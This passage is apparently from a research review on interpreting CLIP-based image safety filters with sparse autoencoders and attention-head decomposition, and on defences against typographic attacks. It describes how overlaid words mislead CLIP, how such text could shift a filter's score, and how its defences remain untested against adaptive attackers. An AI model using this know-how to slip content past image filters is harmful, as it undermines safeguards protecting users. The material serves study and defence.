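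The count of 140 probably understates how many features have a clear meaning, because the vocabulary contained near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a feature for blue would fail the check against the runner-up. The threshold depends on how the researchers prepared the word embeddings. Good matches scored above 0.42 when they left the offset b in, but the best scores were only about 0.2 when they subtracted it. Over 95% of words had the same closest feature either way.

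A more awkward problem for safety work is that the names came from SpLiCE's vocabulary, which has no explicit words. The autoencoder may well learn a direction for explicit content, but that feature would fail the checks or end up with a tamer name.

A larger dictionary may still lack a particular concept. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 features on a layer inside CLIP's image encoder. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 simple visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. It also lacked between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet, although its training pictures came from ImageNet.

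Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether each feature could steer a model's output towards the concept it was named after. They forced each feature on while LLaVA processed a blank white image, and checked whether LLaVA's one-word description matched the feature's name. On this test, 44% of features scored above average, and 39% did on how clearly they matched a concept. Only 19% scored above average on both, close to the 17% expected if the two scores were unrelated. How clearly a feature matched a concept was therefore hardly any guide to whether it could steer the output.

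To fix this, they delete the least useful features and add a set trained on concepts the user specifies. This raised average interpretability by 32% and steerability by 14.5%. A safety team could use the same approach to make sure the dictionary includes the concepts on its list.

Calculating w · d for each feature, where w is the filter's direction, shows what the filter responds to. Running w through a sparse autoencoder, as if it were an image, may give misleading results. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* found that it does so for directions used to control language models. Such directions differ from the embeddings the autoencoder learned from, and they can point away from a feature, which non-negative coefficients cannot express. Both problems could arise with Q16's w because it is a difference between two vectors. Calculating w · d avoids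 them because a dot product can be negative.

### Splitting the encoder into its parts

An auditor can also split the embedding by which part of CLIP's image encoder produced it, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) do in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Each layer of the encoder adds its output to a running total. The attention layers, which move information between patches of the picture, consist of parallel units called heads. The final embedding is therefore a sum over layers, heads and patches, plus some smaller terms. The dot product of each term with w is that term's contribution to a filter's score.

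Most of the pieces have little direct effect. In a ViT-L/14 model, the researchers replaced the direct output of every layer other than the attention layers with its average over many images. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Only the last four attention layers mattered much, which leaves 64 heads to examine.

An algorithm called TextSpan describes a head in words. It takes the head's outputs for many images and 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. It finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation among the outputs, subtracts that direction from the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else with averages, accuracy was still 72.77%. For some heads, the top descriptions share a theme, such as colours, shapes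 or numbers of objects.

Grouping the same sum by patch shows which parts of the picture raised its similarity to a phrase. On a test of separating objects from their backgrounds, these maps labelled 75% of pixels correctly, compared with 70% for the best rival method. An auditor could make a map for each of the 17 reference vectors in Stable Diffusion's checker. The audit that found higher false alarm rates for women made its maps less directly, by hiding random regions of the picture and recording how the score changed.

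*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) points out, however, that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head handles several. If one head responds to both skin and fabric, an auditor cannot tell from its contribution which of the two raised the score. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many heads had no single clear role. They suggest that some may lack a coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may not include the right ones, or that some heads may only make sense together.

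The method also counts only direct effects. If an early layer detects bare skin and a late head passes that information on, the method attributes the whole effect to the late head. The encoder rescales its running total before producing the embedding, and Gandelsman and colleagues treat this scale as fixed for each image. That keeps the sum exact for that image, but removing a head would change the scale, just as removing a feature changes the vector length used to compute cosine similarity.

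### How much a residual can hide

Suppose the rebuilt embedding of a picture has a cosine of c with the original, and the original has length 1. After the best possible rescaling of the rebuilt vector, the residual has length √(1 − c²). That is also the most it can add to a cosine score, which happens if it points in exactly the filter's direction. If it points in a random direction among 768 dimensions, its contribution will typically be about √(1 − c²) / √768:

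| Cosine with the original | Largest possible contribution | Typical contribution if random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

Even a cosine of 0.99 can leave a residual large enough to change the verdict, because the scores of blocked and allowed pictures in Stable Diffusion's checker can differ by a few thousandths. An auditor should compare the residual's contribution to the score with the distance between the score and the threshold. If the contribution is larger than that distance and favours the filter's verdict, the named concepts alone would have produced a different verdict. For the holiday photograph, the contribution and the distance were both 0.03.

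Residuals can also contain structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in language models, some of the reconstruction error could be predicted from the input with a linear function. That part may contain features that the dictionary could have learned. A new autoencoder trained on the rest of the error reconstructed it less well and found features that were harder to interpret. A bigger dictionary may therefore reduce the residual but not eliminate it.

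*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike a language model's training data needed more features and often had a larger reconstruction error. If the same holds for CLIP, a dictionary trained on everyday photographs will do worst on the violent and explicit pictures that matter most to a safety audit. Training on material from the relevant field helps. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text had a smaller reconstruction error on clinical text than general-purpose ones did, and that error had less linear structure. A moderation dictionary trained this way would need a large collection of unsafe images, but the images would not need labels.

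Two dictionaries can also leave equally small residuals but split the same embedding into different concepts. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, note that small changes in an autoencoder's size, starting point or training can produce very different features with a similar error. One dictionary might attribute a blocked picture's score to "skin" and "swimwear", and another to "summer holiday". Rocchi, Fel and Franchi suggest checking whether a few learned features can be combined to recover concepts that people have labelled. It would also make sense for an auditor to train several dictionaries and trust the contributions that recur across them.

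Building the features into CLIP from the start would remove the residual. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, trained a version with 55,296 coordinates, none of them negative and fewer than 1% of them active for a typical input. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on standard classification tests, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary model trained for comparison. A linear filter's score on such an embedding would split exactly into one contribution per coordinate, although people would still have to name the coordinates. This approach would not help with Stable Diffusion's checker or LAION's detector, which work only with OpenAI's CLIP.

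Low reconstruction error may also be a poor guide to how useful the features are for other tasks, as Subhash and Josh concluded in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts of an unfamiliar kind. Both results come from language models, but an auditor of an image filter can easily measure the loss on the one task that matters for the audit by running the filter on the rebuilt embeddings and counting how many verdicts change.

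## Which concepts feature studies have found in these embeddings

No published study appears to have split the score of a deployed image safety filter into named concepts. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases behind Stable Diffusion's checker by guessing words, without decomposing any image. The closest work on safety scores deals with text. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a reward model, a model that rates a chatbot's answers. It selects the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, and GPT-4o grades how relevant each one is to safety. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reads features inside a language model to produce a safety signal while the model is still generating a response.

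The evidence on CLIP-based filters is indirect. Researchers have found concepts that a filter could respond to, but they found them by decomposing CLIP itself or classifiers built on its embeddings for other purposes.

### Unsafe concepts in the model's weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, looked for unsafe concepts without collecting unsafe images. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), analyses the weights of CLIP's attention heads. They applied it to a ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, which has the same design as the OpenAI encoder in Stable Diffusion's checker but different weights.

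Each attention head multiplies the information it gathers by a fixed matrix before adding it to the encoder's running total. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions:

output = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + σ₃(x · u₃)v₃ + …

Here x is the input to the head. The head reads along each direction u and writes along the matching direction v, with strength σ. Each head has 64 of these direction pairs, so the 64 heads in the last four layers have 4,096 pairs in total.

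SITH names a writing direction by projecting it into CLIP's shared space and approximating it with a weighted sum of five phrases. The algorithm picks the phrases one at a time, favouring those that account for what the earlier ones left unexplained. It also favours phrases that resemble those already chosen, so that the list does not mix unrelated ideas. The phrases for one direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and others about red. The phrases for another included "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that this direction represents the number two.

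The phrases come from ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of about 1.35 million concepts. Gentile and colleagues chose it partly because it includes explicit terms, which are missing from the vocabularies of SpLiCE and TextSpan. The researchers call the method data-free, although it uses an average embedding from a large image collection to correct for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

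Checking 4,096 lists by hand was impractical, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini to grade each one from 1 to 5 on how closely it related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They switched off every direction graded 4 or 5 by setting its σ to 0. They set σ to −1 for directions graded 3, which was meant to push embeddings away from unsafe content.

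They tested the edited model on ViSU, a dataset that pairs safe images and captions with unsafe versions. For each query, the model searched a pool containing both kinds. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the matching safe item was among the first ten results:

| Query | Original model | After SITH's edits | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
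| Unsafe caption | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Safe-CLIP is a version of OpenAI's CLIP that other researchers retrained to ignore unsafe content. It did much better than the original on unsafe queries, but somewhat worse on safe ones.

SITH's edits left ordinary retrieval almost unchanged, but they also had very little effect on unsafe retrieval. The largest gain was 1.5 percentage points. Gentile and colleagues present the result as an improvement, especially for unsafe queries, but they did not compare it with the effect of editing random directions.

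Several things could explain the weak effect. The edits changed only the image encoder, so an unsafe caption kept its original embedding. GPT-5-mini graded only lists of phrases, not the inputs that the directions responded to, so any error in the names carried over into the edits. Reversing a direction can also have the opposite of the intended effect, because when x · u is negative, the original head subtracts v and the edited head adds it. Most of the information that separates unsafe images from safe ones may lie outside the directions that GPT-5-mini picked. CLIP seems to contain directions with unsafe names, but this test gives little evidence that they control how it handles unsafe images.

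An auditor could still use SITH by running it on OpenAI's encoder and calculating the dot product of each writing direction with the 17 reference vectors in Stable Diffusion's checker. The auditor would then have a list of directions that can raise or lower the checker's scores, again without collecting unsafe images.

An exploratory project described in a 2024 forum post also found unsafe concepts, this time with a sparse autoencoder. The team trained it on 1.4 million embeddings of ImageNet pictures, made with a larger version of CLIP. About 58,000 of its 163,840 features responded to at least one picture, and some of these represented nudity, kink, or sickness and injury. The post has no examples or measurements for those features, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond their existence.

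The same post shows why automatic labels need checking. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote a label for each feature, and a human reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. One reader of the post noticed that a feature Gemini had labelled "Harmful stereotypes" seemed to respond to casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses. If a filter blocked such photographs because of that feature, an auditor who trusted the label would conclude that the filter was working properly.

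### Harmless concepts that occur with unsafe ones

A classifier can learn to respond to a harmless concept that often appears alongside the one it is meant to detect. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) attributes such associations in CLIP to imbalanced training data.

Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE, which describes an embedding as a weighted list of words, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts in the class "woman". In the class "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

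This finding mostly reflects what is in CIFAR-100, since the clothes SpLiCE identified were in the pictures. To find out whether CLIP itself associates women with swimwear, one would have to check whether SpLiCE also assigns weight to the concept in the remaining 530 or so pictures.

But the finding does show how a trained filter could wrongly flag images of women. If most of the unsafe training images show women, while the safe ones show women and men equally, a trained head can reduce its errors by giving some weight to the direction for "woman" as well as the one for nudity. That would fit the high false alarm rate of LAION's detector on photographs of women, but nobody has decomposed the detector's score to check.

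Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a similar check on a single-layer gender classifier, which they trained on CLIP embeddings of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The classifier reached an F1 of about 0.99. They then used their hierarchical autoencoder to measure six concepts in each photograph and compared these with the classifier's output. A beard was associated with a prediction of "male", blonde hair with "female", and glasses, more weakly, with "male".

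To test whether these concepts influenced the classifier, the researchers increased each one in the embeddings of two photographs, one of a woman and one of a man, then rebuilt the embeddings and ran the classifier again. The predictions moved in the expected directions and then levelled off.

"Glasses" is a better example than "beard" of a concept tracked unintentionally, because a beard is good evidence that a person is male and glasses are not. However, two photographs are too few to show how often glasses would change a prediction. In a separate demonstration, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised a feature for Germany from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30, although only 21 activations in ImageNet's validation set exceeded 15. An embedding edited that heavily may not resemble that of any real picture, so an auditor would learn more by keeping each feature within its normal range.

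The same procedure should work on LAION's detector. An auditor could raise or lower the features for women, skin and swimwear in ordinary photographs and see how the detector's score changes.

### Cues that nobody thought to look for

The gender study tested concepts its researchers had chosen. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, instead searched for features that influenced CLIP more than expected. They trained sparse autoencoders for several versions of CLIP on ImageNet pictures. Each autoencoder had 30,000 features, with at most 64 active at a time.

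They estimated a feature's influence on the similarity between an image and a phrase by multiplying its activation by the gradient. For an active feature, the result is approximately a positive number times

cos(feature, phrase) − cos(feature, image) × cos(image, phrase)

The subtracted part reflects the feature's effect on the length of the embedding. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.10 with the phrase and 0.50 with the image, and the image has a cosine of 0.25 with the phrase. The expression gives 0.10 − 0.50 × 0.25 = −0.025. The feature points slightly towards the phrase but lowers the score, because it adds more to the length of the embedding than to the match. An auditor of Stable Diffusion's checker who looked only at dot products with the reference vectors would get the sign of such a feature's effect wrong.

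To check the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues took ImageNet pictures from 100 categories and removed the ten features estimated to be most influential, one by one, while tracking each picture's similarity to its category name. The area under the resulting curve was roughly 17, compared with about 25 when they removed active features in random order. A smaller area means that the similarity fell faster, so the features with the highest estimates did affect similarity more than active features picked at random.

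How strongly a feature fired was a poorer guide to its effect on the similarity. In the two largest encoders, the results suggested that some of the most active features contributed nothing to the similarity or reduced it.

The team then looked for mistakes. For each ImageNet category, they used about 200 pictures to learn how much each feature normally contributed to the match with the category's name. They compared this with pictures from other categories that also matched the name strongly, and flagged any feature whose influence was more than three standard deviations above normal. After reviewing the flagged features by hand, they had 232 failure cases for one version of CLIP:

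| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Misleading visual associations | 57 |
| Writing in the image | 21 |

Two thirds of the cases came from the wording of the category name. This is a concern for Stable Diffusion's checker because its reference vectors also come from single words and short phrases.

Filters with trained heads may have the opposite weakness. Dreyer and colleagues compared classification by category name with linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings. Category names worked better when visual associations were misleading, while the trained classifiers worked better with ambiguous wording and with writing in the image. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem that ambiguous wording poses for category names, because the researchers found those cases by searching for mistakes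 caused by the names. Using longer descriptions improved the name-based results, particularly for images containing writing.

Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. Two of the most influential features for the "not melanoma" verdict responded to a red or pink tint in the background. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had evidently learned to treat redness as evidence against melanoma.

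They then retrained the classifier on embeddings with random variation added along the direction for red. After retraining, adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

This study is the best available template for auditing a filter with a trained head. It used the features to identify a specific possible flaw, then confirmed the flaw by changing the images themselves, so the conclusion does not depend on the autoencoder being right. Retraining then removed most of the problem. A safety filter could have a similar flaw, in which a harmless property of an image lowers the score of unsafe content.

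### Testing whether a label is right

Most feature names come from the closest word or from the pictures that activate the feature most. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which uses CLIP's text embeddings to name features, cautions that sparsity does not guarantee understandable features. A name is evidence about a filter only after some attempts to disprove it have failed.

One check is whether the feature activates on new examples of the concept but not on other images. *D-Scope* (2026) did this for a nudity feature in an image generator. The feature was chosen from an autoencoder's 18,432 features because it best separated nude from other images in a labelled set. With that many features, one could separate the set well by chance, so the test used 118 new images, 35 of them nude. In 98% of the possible pairs of a nude and a non-nude image, the nude one activated the feature more strongly.

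If the non-nude images were all landscapes, a feature for bare skin would look like a feature for nudity. For a filter like Stable Diffusion's checker, the non-nude images should therefore include swimwear, babies and the foods that seemed to trigger it.

The next check is whether removing the feature changes the result. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares images with and without a misleading cue, selects the features more active when the cue is present, and switches them off to see how accuracy changes. Bhalla and colleagues removed "glasses" and "eyewear" from SpLiCE's descriptions of CelebA photographs. This lowered accuracy at telling whether someone wore glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, but accuracy on gender only from 0.97 to 0.96, so the two words mainly carried information about glasses. But SpLiCE's descriptions leave out the residual, so a filter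 that receives the full embedding might still detect the glasses.

A removal test also needs a control, because removing anything may change the result. Gentile and colleagues included one when they tested SITH on Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds against backgrounds unlike their natural habitat. Switching off directions named after backgrounds and places raised accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% in the worst-performing group of images. Switching off the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 72.0% overall and 45.1% in the worst-performing group. So the improvement came from choosing the right directions, and their names must have been at least roughly correct. SITH's test on unsafe content did not include a control of this kind.

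For a filter that uses cosine similarity, the random features removed as a control should match the tested feature in size as well as number. Removing even an irrelevant feature shortens the embedding and can raise the score, so without a control of equal size, an irrelevant feature could appear to have been lowering the score.

The last check is whether a second autoencoder finds the same concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained autoencoders of several types and sizes on the same embeddings, and between 0 and 238 features per autoencoder passed all their naming checks. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept might therefore find one with a different autoencoder.

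Rotating a set of directions can change which concepts they pick out, even though the rotated directions reconstruct the embeddings equally well. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* compares the raw directions from a singular value decomposition of CLIP embeddings with a rotated version. The rotated directions picked out clear groups of pictures, such as screws or feeding butterflies, while the raw ones gave less coherent groups.

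SITH and the forum project's autoencoder both found directions for nudity, but in different versions of CLIP. Nobody has yet compared two dictionaries on the same encoder to see whether they attribute a filter's score to the same unsafe concepts.

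## Experiments that switch off text reading to stop typographic attacks

Most feature studies describe what CLIP responds to without changing the model, but several teams studying typographic attacks have found the parts of CLIP that respond to written words and switched them off. These attacks are convenient to study because a tester can add a chosen word at a known position in any photograph.

### How the study of neurons exposed the weakness

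*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined single neurons near the end of CLIP's image encoder. Many of them responded to one subject in several forms. A "Spider-Man" neuron responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero and an image of the word "spider". OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

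If a picture and a word activate the same neuron, the later steps of a classifier cannot use that neuron to distinguish them. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore tested whether writing alone could change a classification. Wrong labels on household objects often did. The next test overlaid text on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Linear probes classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", 46.5% as Siamese cats when it was "meow" and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was dollar signs. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed only about 7% of the pixels.

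This is the clearest case of feature analysis exposing a weakness in CLIP, although the discovery did not come from studying neurons alone. According to the article's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and proposed the attacks after the team discovered that it used text to classify images. The researchers found the three attacks above by looking for neurons that were sensitive to text. They found six others, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying short category names. "Shark" worked on 62.2% of photographs, more often than two of the three attacks found through neurons. A search through category names would not have found "meow", but anyone who suspected that CLIP could read could have found attacks without examining its internal features.

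The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, and OpenAI points out that pen and paper are enough. Writing in an image could in principle raise or lower an embedding-based filter's score, causing false alarms as well as misses.

### Finding the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated where written words enter CLIP's embedding. They tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. They printed the name of a wrong category at a random position on a copy of each photograph.

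The researchers then trained two linear probes on the summary vector at every layer of the encoder, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. Accuracy on objects rose gradually, while accuracy on words stayed low through the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half of the encoder, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models. The increases came from the attention layers, which move information from the image patches into the summary vector, so they focused on the heads in those layers.

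To rank the heads, they took 10,000 photographs with little or no writing and added text at the bottom centre of each. They scored each head by adding up, over all the photographs,

attention to the patches containing text / attention to all patches

A few heads, all in the second half of the encoder, scored far higher than the rest. The probe's accuracy on words began to rise steeply only after the layers containing these heads.

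The last step is to choose which heads to switch off, which requires no retraining. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the procedure sets one head's contribution to the summary vector to zero at a time and measures accuracy on photographs with and without added text. It keeps the head switched off only if accuracy on the photographs with text improves. It stops when accuracy on the photographs without text has fallen by one percentage point, or after too many heads in a row have failed to help.

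The table gives the results, in percent, on the 100 ImageNet categories. The blurring column is for a simpler defence, in which text-detection software finds the writing and blurs it before CLIP receives the image.

| Model | Heads switched off | With added text, original model | With added text, heads off | With added text, blurred | No added text, original model | No added text, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
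| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 | 84.7 |

Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on text images by 16.7 to 22.06 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. The method also helped with photographs of real handwritten notes, which the procedure had not used to choose the heads. But added text still lowered ViT-G's accuracy by about 14 points after the defence. The one-point limit applies only to the categories used to choose the heads, and ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a set of aircraft photographs.

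Blurring the text worked better than switching off heads in every model, and it requires no knowledge of CLIP's internal workings. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that blurring adds a step for every image, whereas a model with its heads switched off needs no extra computation. They also value their method for what it reveals about the encoder.

### Evidence that these heads cause the errors

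A head that attends to text might not contribute to the misclassification. To test this, Hufe and colleagues changed how much the selected heads attended to the picture. In each head, they set the summary vector's attention to itself to a fixed share α and divided the remaining 1 − α among the patches in their original proportions.

Suppose a head originally gives 40% of its attention to the summary vector, 45% to patches with text and 15% to other patches. Patches with text get three quarters of the attention that goes to patches. If α is 0.7, 30% of the head's attention is left for all patches, so those with text get 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5%. If α is 1, they get none.

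The researchers varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the attacks became less effective as α rose. This dose-response pattern is much stronger evidence than a single ablation, because general damage to the network would not explain why the attacks get stronger when the same heads attend more to the picture.

In the smallest model, one head's attention to the patches also depended on whether text was present. It was higher for a photograph with added text than for an unaltered one about 89% of the time. The researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in unaltered photographs with high attention values.

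### Suppressing features instead of heads

A head that carries text may also have other functions, so switching off individual features could in theory be more precise than switching off the whole head. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues tests this on ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer, each with up to 49,152 features.

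They first measured how much control a feature gives over the model's output. They forced one feature to a high value across the whole image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score squares the changes and adds them up. If a feature moves all the probability onto n words equally, the score is

n × (1/n)² = 1/n

A feature that promotes a single word therefore scores 1, and one that promotes ten words equally scores 0.1. At a cutoff of 0.1, 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 met the cutoff, and about 100 moved all the probability to one concept. The model's own neurons met it at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. When the researchers sampled a quarter of the last layer's features and a quarter of its neurons, steering the features could reach about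 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering the neurons could reach about 50.

The remaining features may still be useful. Some may work only in combination, and the vocabulary may lack the right words to describe others. But an auditor can't assume that turning one feature up or down will have a specific effect on a filter.

To counter typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues selected 495 features, about 1% of the total, that were more active on images with added text or pointed in similar directions to those that were. Suppressing them lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and raised accuracy on three sets of attack images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. They compared this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that trains an extra token to put before each category name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Defense-Prefix reached 73%, 66% and 83%, so neither method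 was clearly better. The two methods combined reached 73%, 67% and 88%.

The paper reports that suppression works best in the middle layers, but this finding comes from tasks other than the typographic test. When hair colour interfered with gender classification, suppression worked best in layers 7 and 8, where it raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1%. When birds appeared on misleading backgrounds, it worked best in layer 2, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%. The typographic test used only the last layer, so it is unclear whether suppressing text features in earlier layers would work better.

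### A separate dictionary for each head

Liu, Ye and colleagues (not the team that developed Latent Guard) combined the two approaches in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026). They trained a separate dictionary for every head in the last fifth of the encoder and used the features to decide which heads carried text. They then switched off those heads' attention to the picture, as Hufe and colleagues had done with α = 1.

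One of the two ways of choosing the heads uses a clarity score, which is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every pair of images among those that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images look alike, while a feature for printed text has a low score because its images, such as a camera lens, a book cover and a shop sign, may have only the writing in common. The method switches off any head whose average clarity is at least one standard deviation below the mean for its layer. It doesn't need labelled images or images with added text.

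The text attribution score does need added text, though not object labels. For each patch of an image, it calculates

attention to the patch × (patch's match with the feature − average match)

If the attention-weighted average match is 2, a patch with 30% of the attention and a match of 2 scores 0.3 × (2 − 2) = 0, while one with 10% of the attention and a match of 7 scores 0.1 × (7 − 2) = 0.5. A patch that receives a lot of attention but matches the feature no more than average therefore scores zero, whereas Dyslexify's ranking would count it. Liu and colleagues average the positive scores over the text patches and over the rest of the image, then divide the text average by the sum of the two averages.

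They tested both scores on five sizes of OpenCLIP and four sets of attack images. Disentangling and PAINT are small sets of photographs with words on sticky notes, RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 real and synthetic attacks, and the fourth set has 5,000 photographs to which an AI image editor added signs, watermarks and other writing. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models, in percent:

| Method | No added text | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | AI-edited |
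|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity score, conditional | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |

The largest gain was 46.9 percentage points, for ViT-H on Disentangling. That dataset has fewer than 200 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. On PAINT, the new method was almost level with Dyslexify.

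Liu and colleagues also ran the control experiment that the SITH study of unsafe directions lacked. They switched off 20 random sets of heads, each as large as the set chosen by clarity score. On average, this changed accuracy on text images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, so the choice of heads matters, though the margin was only 0.2 points in the largest model.

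The benefit of the dictionaries is less clear. A similar attribution measure that used no dictionary predicted each head's real effect better than the researchers' text attribution score did. The separate dictionaries mainly helped the clarity score, which was the best predictor overall but did much worse with one shared dictionary per layer. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026), used random directions within each head instead of learned dictionaries and still found heads whose removal improved object recognition under attack. Anyone can print words on photographs, so a method that doesn't need such images saves a defender little effort.

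The clarity score became much worse at predicting which heads mattered when the images used for scoring all contained words from the same set of five. CLIP places images with the same word close together, so a feature for text begins to look like a feature for an object. Safety teams might have the same problem with a moderation dataset full of pictures with one website's watermark.

### Switching off heads only when they respond strongly

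The clarity score cost the largest model 3.3 points of ordinary accuracy, well over the one-point average. To reduce such losses, Liu and colleagues made the intervention conditional. They measured the length of each selected head's contribution to the summary vector on ordinary images without text, and recorded its mean μ and standard deviation σ. When a new image gives a length of φ, the method switches off the head only if

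(φ − μ) / σ > θ

This cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection. However, the best threshold θ was often low, at 0.25 in four of the ten combinations of model and score. If the lengths followed a normal distribution, about 40% of ordinary images would exceed that value, so "unusually strong" is an overstatement. The researchers also chose θ by measuring accuracy on attack images, which requires knowing the correct object in each. Only the unconditional version with the clarity score needs no labels.

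The approach did little for vision-language models, which often use the vectors of all the patches instead of one summary vector. With the selected heads switched off, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the easiest attack questions rose from 49.9% to 52.3%, and Qwen3-VL 8B's from 74.1% to 75.8%. InternVL3.5 8B's accuracy hardly changed. On Gemma, switching off random heads worked about as well, except on the hardest questions. A vision-language guard would probably gain little from this defence.

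### No adaptive attacks

None of these defences has been tested against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it. Hufe and colleagues say such a test was not feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable, which means an attacker can't calculate small improvements to a word the way PGD does for pixels. But an adaptive attacker doesn't need gradients. Goh and colleagues found some of their attacks by trying category names and keeping the ones that worked, and the same approach would work against a model with heads switched off. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could use their findings to design images that draw more attention from the heads they identified.

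Liu and colleagues say their evaluation does not cover adaptive attacks. They expect the defence to hold when an attacker only changes the wording or font, because the selected heads respond to the general look of writing. Scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in the smallest model, and a similar one in ViT-H. They think attackers could plausibly get around the defence by using writing that looks very different from ordinary print, or attacks that work through heads outside the selected set.

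### Why the results may not carry over to safety filters

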